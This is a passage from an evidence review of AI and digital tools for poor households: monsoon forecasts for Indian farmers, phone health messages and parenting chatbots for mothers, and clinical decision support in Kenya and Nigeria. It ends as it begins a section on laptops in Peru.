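Food consumption rose by 7%, or about 3 US cents per person a day, across all households offered the forecast. This increase is statistically significant on its own, but not after adjusting for the number of outcomes examined. Spending on other things fell slightly, though that may be chance. Together, these estimates imply that total consumption rose by only about 1.5%. A combined index of consumption, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 SD, just enough to be significant. The forecast probably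 helped, but the evidence on living standards is much weaker than the evidence on planting.

The profit figures are weaker still. Heavy floods hit the area in July, and 54% of farmers reported losing crops to them. Farmers who had received good news had spent about $440 more on their crops, so they had more to lose. Among farmers without flood losses, good news raised the harvest by 57%, but the $498 gain in profit has a margin of error of about $1,000 either way. Burlig and colleagues had not planned to split the sample this way. In the full sample, all three profit estimates are negative, so the extra food is hard to attribute to better harvests. Lower debts or income from other businesses may have paid for it, but those estimates are also imprecise.

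Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that one season's profits are a poor test of any forecast. If a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of flooding, farmers pay for precautions, and the flood doesn't come, a trial that year would record the cost of the precautions and none of the benefit. Aitken and colleagues propose checking whether farmers change their decisions, since people who understand an accurate forecast will change their plans only if they expect to be better off. The Telangana forecast passes that test. But a government can't use the test to learn how much farmers gained, which matters because a poor family needs the gain to be large enough to notice.

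### How the AI forecast works

For the 2025 programme, Aitken and colleagues combined two AI weather models with historical records:

1. They used 124 years of rain-gauge data to estimate how likely the rains are to begin in each week, and updated the odds as the season passed. In one area, the records give a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June. If they haven't begun by that date, the chance is 42%, because all the earlier dates have dropped out.
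2. They ran two AI models to predict rainfall. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), learned entirely from past weather data, while Google's NeuralGCM combines machine learning with the physics of the atmosphere.
3. A statistical formula blended the three sources, with weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. A predicted wet spell counts for more at a time of year when rain usually lasts, and for less when a dry spell often follows.

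The forecast gives the probability that lasting rain will begin in each of the next four weeks, for squares of land roughly 200 km across. Rain counts as lasting if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days.

To test the blend, the researchers predicted each year from 2000 to 2024 with a formula fitted to the other years. They compared its errors with those of an attentive farmer who knows when the rains usually start and can see that they haven't yet. This comparison is demanding but sensible, because a forecast is no use to a farmer who could have done as well without it. One week ahead, the blend's error was about 15% smaller than the farmer's. The advantage shrank with each further week but lasted to the fourth. In a separate test on 1965–1978, it lasted only to the third.

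Beyond one week, the AI models alone did not meet the researchers' standard for sending out a forecast, so the longest-range predictions rely heavily on old rain-gauge records. The models' training data also covered most of the test years, which could have made them look more accurate than they are, though the researchers think this made little difference.

The 2025 season was a cleaner test because the researchers published their predictions as they made them. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend's predictions had about 20% less error than predictions based on the usual dates. According to the Innovation Commission, the blend predicted the pause three weeks ahead, and farmers got no warning of it from any other forecast.

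### From 497 households to 38 million phones

The trial and the national programme differed in almost everything except the subject of the forecast.

| | Telangana trial, 2022 | National programme, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Potsdam Institute's statistical method | Two AI models blended with rainfall records |
| Notice | At least a month | Up to four weeks, updated weekly |
| Delivery | Explained in person | Text message |
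| Scale | 497 households in 100 villages | About 38 million farmers in 13 states |
| Comparison group | Villages chosen by lottery | None for the text messages |

PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* lists the 13 states, and Telangana is not among them. The messages also came too late for some farmers. In 7 of the 28 squares that received forecasts, lasting rain had begun before the first message went out.

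Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed by phone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar had adjusted their planting. The survey covered about 11,000 farmers but had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their sowing every year, with or without a forecast. The callers worked for government call centres, so some farmers may have given a polite answer, as some did about lime in Kenya. The figures also don't show how many farmers read the message. PxD's *Scaling Insights* reports that, in a survey of 339 farmers after a smaller pilot in 2024, 39% used the forecast to decide when to plant and 30% used it to decide which crops to grow.

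PxD ran a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha in 2025. Farmers in 57 areas got voice calls as well as texts, while farmers in 61 areas got only texts. The comparison can measure what the calls add, but not whether the texts work. As of early December 2026, no randomized estimate of the AI texts' effect on harvests or incomes seems to have appeared.

Trials in other countries show that a text message can be enough to help farmers. The Innovation Commission cites studies in which farmers in Ghana used forecasts sent to their phones to time planting and fertilizer, and farmers in Benin cut costs and raised yields. Most of these forecasts covered the coming days, and these are easier to act on than odds for the coming month. The Indian text service studied by Fafchamps and Minten sent up to a hundred messages a month. The Commission suggests it had no effect because farmers may have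 missed the forecasts among so many messages.

Arun Shanker, a plant scientist at an Indian institute for dryland farming, wants the messages to include soil moisture and heat as well. He warns in *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025) that after a wrong early forecast, farmers can lose their seedlings and part of the season, and have to pay to sow again. Aitken and colleagues chose to send probabilities instead of instructions partly because farmers differ in how much risk they can bear. A family with a salary may accept a 30% chance that the first rains will fail, but that risk may be far too high for a family that lives off its field.

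In May 2026, India's weather service launched its own AI-based system, which gives weekly forecasts for 3,196 blocks, or subdistricts, mainly in areas that depend on rain (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). By late June, rainfall was 43% below normal (Srivastava 2026, *43% Less Rain*). *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth 2026) describes a delayed monsoon, erratic June rains and weak local advice. An onset forecast helps only partly in such a year, since it predicts when the rain will start and not how much will fall.

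### The $100 and $560 claims

The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the Chicago initiative behind the 2025 forecasts, said the forecasts were likely to generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar the government invested. The announcement gives no calculation, but the estimate is probably based on the Innovation Commission's figures. The Commission puts the programme's total cost at 2.7 cents per farmer, so a return of 100 to 1 requires an average gain of only $2.70. It cites four trials with gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, and even the lowest gain would imply a return of 185 to 1.

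None of those four trials tested AI monsoon forecasts. One studied the Odisha voice service, which also gives farming advice, and another sent Colombian farmers crop prices along with the weather. The Telangana trial allows a rough check of Kremer's claim. Its food gain is about $4.35 a month for a household of five. If that lasted five months, texts would need only an eighth of the effect of a personal visit to be worth $2.70. The claim is plausible, but it is a projection, and nobody has measured the return. As with the lime messages, the ratio is high because the cost is tiny, and a gain of $2.70 a year is about a seventh of a cent a day per household member.

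The basis of the World Bank's figure, a saving of up to $560 per farmer, is harder to establish. It is far above the Telangana trial's average effect on savings net of debt, which was $184 and not statistically significant. The figure may describe only one group of farmers. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the trial paper, reported that farmers who received bad news from the forecast halved their debts and substantially increased their net savings. Because $560 is a maximum, multiplying it by 38 million would overstate the total savings.

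### Labourers, women and people without a registered phone

The farmers in the Telangana trial cultivated 2.5 hectares on average, while the average holding in the state is 1 hectare. The 2024 draft suggested that the farmers likely to gain most were worse off to begin with, but this finding rests on noisy profit data. Poorer farmers may find an unfavorable forecast easier to act on than a favorable one, because planting less saves money, while planting more takes cash or credit.

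Landless labourers have no planting decisions to make, so a forecast affects them mainly through the work farmers offer. Farmers who received a good forecast spent $263 more on labour, about a third more. A bad forecast had no clear effect on that spending, but farmers who received one earned less from working on other people's land. In Benin, part of the farmers' gain came from lower labour costs, and if they saved by hiring less, labourers lost wages. A forecast could therefore help landless families in a good year and hurt them in a bad one, unless they also hear it in time to look for work elsewhere. The Telangana trial surveyed farmers but not the people they hire, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

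The ministry sent its texts to phone numbers it already had. According to PxD, some recipients came from a national scheme that pays landholding farmers. A woman who farms land held in her husband's name may therefore hear the forecast only if he passes it on. Tenants whose landlords are on the list, and people who have changed numbers or cannot read, may also have to rely on someone else to tell them.

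Farmers who don't receive a forecast may not learn about it from their neighbours. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no sign that farmers who got the forecast changed the expectations of others in their village, though the estimate is imprecise and people may share more once they trust the source. The Innovation Commission reports that in Pakistan, farmers whose neighbours received forecasts did adjust their behaviour. It recommends radio, which requires neither a phone nor a list of phone numbers. Telangana's government plans to add voice notes and images for people who read poorly, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

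## Phone messages and chatbots for mothers in India and Peru

India's government also uses the phone numbers it has on file for Kilkari, a service that calls pregnant women and new mothers once a week with recorded health advice. They need only a basic phone and don't have to be able to read, but the service covered only about a fifth of pregnancies in its 13 states in 2018. In a randomized trial, the calls changed which contraceptives couples used but not how mothers fed their babies. In rural Peru, an AI parenting chatbot slightly improved young children's development, at about a fifteenth of the cost of home visits.

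### How Kilkari enrols women

The charity BBC Media Action designed Kilkari and handed it over to the government in April 2019, after it had reached over 10 million subscribers. A woman can receive up to 72 calls, each a little over a minute long, between the fourth month of pregnancy and her child's first birthday. Family planning takes up the most time (18%), followed by vaccination, nutrition and infant feeding.

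A local health worker writes down each woman's phone number and the date of her last period for a government database, so women do not sign up themselves. Kilkari's software checks the record and works out which message is due each week. If nobody answers, it tries up to nine times over four days before moving on to the next week's message (Bashingwa, Mohan and colleagues, *Assessing exposure to Kilkari*, 2021).

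### The trial in Madhya Pradesh

LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, tested the service in four districts of Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India. They went from house to house to find 5,095 pregnant women who had access to a phone during the day. They randomly assigned 2,695 to receive the calls and 2,400 to receive none. They interviewed 4,423 of the women again about a year after the birth.

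Someone answered at least one call on 95% of the phone numbers. About 65% of subscribers heard at least half the content of the calls they answered. But 44% of the women in the trial changed their SIM card before the final interview, and those who had been receiving calls stopped getting them when they did.

| Outcome | Women offered calls | Women not offered calls | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
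| Fed the baby only breast milk for six months | 10.8% | 10.4% | No |
| Used a reversible contraceptive since the birth | 33.7% | 30.0% | Yes |
| Woman or husband sterilised since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% | Yes |
| Using any family planning now | 69.1% | 69.7% | No |
| Child had the vaccines due at 10 weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | Just |
| Child fully vaccinated at 12 months | 41.7% | 40.5% | No |
| Gave birth in a health facility | 94.4% | 93.4% | No |

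Breastfeeding was the main outcome, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about two and a half percentage points. LeFevre and colleagues use interviews with mothers to explain why there was no larger increase. Many families give babies water and a herbal tonic called *ghutti*. Mothers took the advice to give only breast milk to mean that milk should be the baby's main food, and they didn't think of *ghutti* as food. Older relatives also recommended it.

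The contraceptive result is more convincing, but family planning did not increase overall, as some couples apparently used condoms instead of sterilisation. This may suit couples who want another child later, but condoms fail more often. The vaccination result is weak because LeFevre and colleagues compared the groups on more than 100 outcomes, and about five in every hundred would look significant by chance even if the messages had no effect. One difference went the wrong way, with fewer mothers in the Kilkari group breastfeeding immediately after birth. Apart from vaccinations, the results rely on what parents told interviewers.

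### How many women are lost at each step

The trial's researchers found the women on their own, whereas the national service depends on government records to find them. *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes* (Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues, 2022) followed the service's 2018 records from enrolment to the child's first birthday. Its percentages imply the following losses per 1,000 pregnant women.

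| Step | Women remaining |
|---|---|
| Pregnant in one of the 13 states | 1,000 |
| Enrolled from a usable government record | 210 |
| Someone answered one of the first six calls | 168 |
| Still enrolled at the child's first birthday | 66 |

The last figure could be about 82, because the paper also applies the 21% to women who had answered a call. Either way, the biggest drop occurs before the phone rings. Kilkari's software rejected 70% of the 13.6 million records it received, mostly because of invalid dates or duplicate phone numbers. Coverage ranged from 77% of pregnancies in Delhi to 3% in Bihar, one of India's poorest states.

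Bashingwa and colleagues found that 58% of subscribers answered their first call after the birth, too late for advice about pregnancy. The software also removed people who heard less than a quarter of each message for six weeks, because the system lacked the capacity to serve everyone. They made up two-thirds of all removals.

Poorer women are more likely to drop out at several of these steps. Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, report a gap of 47 percentage points in phone access between the richest and poorest women. In the trial, the software reached 60% of the richest fifth of women within five attempts, but only 40% of the poorest fifth. Poorer women also heard less of the content and changed SIM cards more often. The poorest women therefore benefit most from repeated dialling and probably lose most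 when low listeners are removed.

If the national service affected its subscribers as much as the trial affected its participants, the use of reversible contraceptives would rise by about 0.8 percentage points across all pregnant women (21% of 3.7). That would still mean many more couples using them in a country of India's size, but the rise is far smaller than in the trial.

The apparent gains in the trial were largest among the poorest women. In the poorest fifth, those who had heard at least half of the family planning content were 15.8 percentage points more likely to use a reversible contraceptive than those who had not. This difference may not be an effect of the calls, because the lottery did not determine who listened.

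Comparisons by schooling have the same weakness, and they conflict. For contraception, the gap between women with higher education and women with no schooling was 30 points among listeners and 15 among non-listeners. For full vaccination, listening was associated with a much larger difference among women with no schooling than among those with secondary education. The evidence is too weak to show which women gained most.

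### Who holds the family's phone

A phone in the house may be of little use to the mother. *Does having a mobile phone matter?*, which uses India's 2015 national health survey, reports that 93% of households had a mobile phone, but only 48% of women, and 42% of rural women, had one they could use. IANS's *Women's health and digital inclusion see sharp improvement in India* (2026) reports that women's digital inclusion has since improved significantly, according to the latest survey.

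Scott, Shinde and colleagues (2021) interviewed 29 mothers from the Kilkari trial and many of their relatives for *Freedom within a cage*. Almost all the families said women were free to use the phone, but men bought the phones, paid for the credit and usually carried the shared handset. One very poor couple had a single phone, which the husband took to work. His wife could use it only in the mornings and evenings, and he answered every call. Women who had their own phones often left them in one place while they worked around the house, and sometimes waited weeks for their husbands to add credit.

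Someone in each of these families had listened to a good share of the calls, so other women in the area probably had less access. The trial's researchers estimated that only about half of the pregnant women in the four districts had access to a phone during the day.

Calls can still help when the husband answers. LeFevre and colleagues suggest that husbands listening to the messages may explain part of the rise in condom use, which accounted for most of the increase in contraceptive use. But a husband who takes a call at work may never pass on a message about breastfeeding.

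### A parenting chatbot in Peru

*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* (Fink, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with home visits in the Cajamarca region of the Andes. The trial enrolled 2,461 mothers with babies aged three to nine months. The researchers randomly assigned whole communities, so that 1,174 families were offered the chatbot, 317 were offered home visits and 970 were offered neither.

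Staff visited each family in the chatbot group and connected the mother through WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger or an app. She then received a weekly message suggesting activities to do with her child. Experts had written the activities, and the AI chose among them based on the child's age and development and the mother's comments on earlier suggestions. She could also ask questions and look up what children usually do at each age. Every family got a printed booklet of activities, with instructions for reconnecting after losing a phone.

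Families in the home-visit group saw a trained worker every two weeks for 18 months and received toys and books. Fieldworkers tested the children at about age two and a half.

| | Chatbot | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on child development | 0.11 SD (0.02–0.19) | 0.17 SD (0.03–0.30) |
| Middle child moves from the 50th percentile to | about the 54th | about the 57th |
| Effect on how much parents said they played, read and talked with the child | 0.04 SD (not significant) | 0.29 SD |
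| Cost per child over 18 months | $41 | $654 |

Both effects are small, and their ranges overlap so much that the trial cannot show that visits work better. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the money needed to visit 1,000 children would provide the chatbot for nearly 16,000. Nearly half of the chatbot's $41 pays for the initial visit and the booklet, so the service is not fully automated. The $41 also excludes the families' phones and data.

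It is unclear how the chatbot helped. Parents in that group did not report doing significantly more with their children, and observers saw no significant change in how parents treated their children. The booklet may have contributed, but the trial did not test it separately. One of the researchers works for the company that provides the chatbot, though she had no access to the main data.

Fink and colleagues describe use of the chatbot as high but give no month-by-month figures. They estimated very similar effects for regular users, who stayed active for at least six months, and for everyone offered the chatbot. If the benefit came only from long use, regular users should have gained more, unless nearly everyone was a regular user.

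Staff could not connect 166 of the 1,174 families (14%), either because they had no phone or the setup failed. These families were poorer and had much less schooling. The average effect of 0.11 SD includes them. Among all the families offered the chatbot, the estimated gains were largest for those with the most and the least wealth, and small for those in the middle. The same pattern held for schooling. Fink and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the groups were too small to establish whether poorer children gained more or less. The wealth groups are also relative, so they do not identify the extremely poor.

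One solution would be to send home visitors only to the families that staff cannot connect. At the trial's prices, this would cost about $130 per family on average, a fifth of the cost of visiting every family.

### Why most ParentText users stopped within days

Enrolment figures can be a poor measure of how much people use a chatbot. In *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026) studied how 1,293 caregivers in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines used another parenting chatbot, ParentText. The course lasts 38 days, but the median user stayed for two days and completed one module. Only about 6%, or 80 people, completed at least a quarter of the content.

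After a week, 51% of users were still active in Malaysia, 19% in Jamaica and 13% in the Philippines, where the programme had recruited low-income families through a cash transfer scheme. By day 30, the shares had fallen to 8%, 1% and 1%. Klapow and colleagues propose measuring "effective access", which counts people only if they stay long enough to receive a meaningful part of a programme, whereas enrolment figures alone would count all 1,293 users as reached.

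Much of the problem came from the design. ParentText sent three sets of messages a day and moved on to new material whether or not the parent had finished the old. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger restrict automated messaging of people who haven't replied within 24 hours, so a parent who missed a day might not get a reminder. The chatbot followed a script and often failed to recognize misspelled or late replies. One Filipino parent said the program didn't recognize a reply that was late because the parent had been cooking.

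Klapow and colleagues lacked the data to test whether poorer parents dropped out sooner. They also did not measure whether brief use helped, so some parents may have left with the advice they needed. A review panel recommended one message a day, courses of two to four days, and reminders of the kind the platforms allow.

### What AI adds to recorded calls

| | Kilkari | Peruvian chatbot | ParentText |
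|---|---|---|---|
| Phone needed | Any mobile phone | One that runs a messaging service or app | One that runs a messaging service |
| Choice of content | Fixed by stage of pregnancy or child's age | AI chooses from activities written by experts | Fixed daily sequence for the child's age group |
| When a parent doesn't respond | Up to nine calls a week | Weekly messages, and a booklet on reconnecting | Few reminders after 24 hours |

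AI lets a mother ask her own question and get suggestions that suit her child. A language model could also handle the misspellings that ParentText's script couldn't. But the Peruvian trial did not compare its chatbot with recorded calls or a fixed series of messages, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from AI. The staff visit at the start may have helped as much as the AI did.

AI could also help tailor a service like Kilkari. *Can we design the next generation of digital health communication programs* proposes using it to divide the audience into groups and offer each group different services. This might make the calls more useful to the women who get them, but it would not help a woman whose record has the wrong phone number.

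A written chatbot would also exclude many women whom a recorded call can reach. In the Kilkari trial, which included only women with access to a phone, about 22% had a smartphone and 30% could open and read a text message, while 85% could follow the prompts in an automated call. Smartphones have spread since then, but spoken AI would still suit more of these women than written AI. In October 2026, a project in Dewas, also in Madhya Pradesh, began using AI to ask about pregnant women's health, check-ups and diet and to send alerts about danger signs, according to Nai Dunia's *एआई पूछेगा मां और बच्चे की सेहत का हाल* (2026). If such a service relies on the family's phone, a husband who takes it to work will still answer instead of his wife. AI used by health workers avoids this problem, but only for women who see a health worker.

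## AI decision support for clinicians in Kenya

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. It is one of the most closely studied AI tools for health workers. Because clinicians use the tool, patients don't need a phone to benefit from it. In a 2025 study, doctors who reviewed the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. A randomized trial later that year found no clear improvement in patients' health.

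### From the clinician's notes to a coloured alert

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that one of them, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

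Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works:

1. The officer types into an electronic patient record, which has separate fields for the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.
2. Each time she leaves one of these fields, the software sends what she has written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It adds a summary of treatment guidelines, details of what the clinics can do, and examples of minor and serious problems.
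3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. A green tick means there is no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate problem, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert fills a pop-up window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she still makes the decision.

An earlier version gave advice only when officers requested it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Officers would have learned to ignore red alerts if they saw too many, so Penda reserved them for problems such as missing vital signs and became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history.

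### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

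| Type of error | Reduction with AI (95% range) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, so errors were still very common even with AI. The doctors also often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error.

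The software had little effect until managers promoted it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and officers left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then had colleagues coach the officers and told each one how they compared with the others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. Officers also seem to have learned from the tool, since the first check came back red in 35% of visits, down from 45%.

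The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI, compared with 13.0 without it. At that rate, an officer who used to see 30 patients a day would see 24, which would be a serious problem in a crowded public clinic.

Patients in the AI group did not report clearly better health than the others. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and most of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

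### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Interviewers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Kenyan family doctors who did not know which officers had AI then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, or died.

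Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment, however, the results suggest that the odds of failure were about a quarter lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not establish that AI helped.

The raw rates and the adjusted ratio can point in opposite directions because the adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and allows for differences between officers. In the following made-up example, AI reduces failures at both clinics but seems to increase them overall.

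| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The overall rate is higher with AI only because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. The Kenyan trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but 9% of the comparison patients, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The within-clinic estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate is very imprecise. The adjusted figure is therefore fairer. It is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

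### What a rare outcome does to a trial

The trial had over 9,000 patients, but its power to detect an effect depended mostly on how many of them had the outcome. With about 100 failures in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 25. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkably large effect for software that only comments on notes. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, based on a standard formula and the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer.

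Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are even rarer, affecting 17 patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on such events would take over 100,000 patients. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one remains possible and could be worth having at a low enough price.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

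The family doctors also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better grade were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

The care officers gave patients changed much less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group. Six of 30 antimalarial prescriptions in the AI group went to patients without a positive test, compared with 7 of 29 in the comparison group. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children. Some of these comparisons involve too few patients to rule out moderate improvements.

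Officers often did not fully follow the advice in the most serious alerts. The doctors reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The doctors considered the officer's response to the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

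Using the language model cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the computers, the patient record system and the staff who maintain it. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs. If that saving is real, it exceeds the cost of using the model, but Agweyu and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

### Why patients were not measurably healthier

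Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without much treatment. A better diagnosis of a cold makes little difference to how the patient feels two weeks later. Better treatment of high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but a 14-day trial cannot detect that benefit. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than officers elsewhere.

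These explanations are plausible if care really improved, but it may not have. Officers may not have followed enough of the advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda's earlier campaign, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The comparison officers may also have improved. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some of these officers had probably used AI Consult before. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

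AI may also have improved the notes more than the care. The tool prompts officers to write down more, and by the end of the 2025 study their notes were about a fifth longer than those of officers without it. A doctor grading the notes may give a higher mark for an examination that the officer would have done anyway but not recorded. The Kenyan doctors never saw the patients, so in neither study could they tell whether the officers made better decisions or just kept better records.

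### Doctors who saw the same patients in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did separate them, at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan, so the AI did not affect the patient's care. The doctor later graded both plans without being told which one had used AI.

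After receiving the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell slightly, from 38% to about 36%, while the number of unhelpful tests rose.

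University doctors also graded the written plans for 59 patients, chosen because the doctor on site had found serious problems or a large change between the two plans. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the plans revised with AI. The on-site doctors, who had examined these patients, found errors only 4 points less often, a difference that could be chance. The university doctors had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But the on-site doctors had met the patients and may have known which treatments were likely to work for them.

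Laboratory tests provided an objective check. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the health workers would have tested four without AI and five with it. The AI led them to request 27 more anaemia tests in total, so nearly all the extra tests were for patients without anaemia.

The model's advice was part of the problem, since only 53% of its suggested changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. The advice improved a little when the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's.

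The Kano results make it more likely that some of the improvement in Kenya was only in the written records, but they do not prove it, because the tools and staff differed between the two studies. Newer models have since surpassed those tested in both studies. A newer model might give better advice, but its advice would still depend on what the health worker noticed and wrote down.

### Other evidence from Rwanda and Pakistan

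The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Most of the other recent evidence from poorer countries is about how well AI, or a doctor using it, answers questions.

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested the diagnostic reasoning of 58 doctors after they had all taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI and recognise its mistakes. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those who used ordinary online resources, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where some of the researchers work. The gain was much larger than either Kenyan study found, but scores on a reasoning test do not depend on whether a patient mentions a symptom, can afford the medicine or takes it.

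In Rwanda, researchers collected more than 5,000 questions from community health workers and compared answers from AI models with answers from local clinicians. The AI answers were generally better and far cheaper, though slightly worse in the local language, according to a summary by CHW Central (2026). PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a Rwandan trial in which health workers use AI during their visits, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

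### Who attends Penda's clinics

Most Penda clinics are in low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi. Many of the patients are not rich, but neither Kenyan study measured their income, and there are signs that few were extremely poor. Insurance paid for more than half of the visits in the 2025 study. In the trial's comparison group, patients spent an average of $3.85 on antibiotics alone, which is at least two days' total consumption for the average person in extreme poverty. The trial also excluded anyone the interviewers could not contact afterwards.

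Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI might help more in clinics with lower standards than Penda's, because officers there make more mistakes that it could correct. But AI Consult needs electricity, an internet connection and an officer who types notes during the visit. Penda introduced its electronic records in 2017 and had years of practice with simpler software before it added AI. A rural clinic that keeps paper records would need most of this first, which would cost far more than $0.04 per patient.

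Even then, the tool would help only people who get to a clinic. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could prevent in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better clinical decisions might save some of these people. The other 40% of deaths occur among people who had not received care, a group in which the extreme poor are probably overrepresented.

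## Laptops in Peru and adaptive learning software in India

Schools can give poor children access to computers that their families could not afford. Peru gave laptops to hundreds of thousands of pupils, but randomized trials found that the laptops did not improve their mathematics or reading. In India, pupils learned considerably more when they practised on software that set exercises at their level. Government schools there have also achieved large gains, provided someone made sure that pupils used the software.

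### One Laptop per Child in rural Peru

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced One Laptop per Child in 2005. They expected children to learn by exploring a cheap, sturdy laptop and sharing what they found with classmates. The team advertised a price of $100 per laptop, but governments paid about $200, which was nearly half of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in a year. Peru bought about 902,000 laptops, more than any other country.

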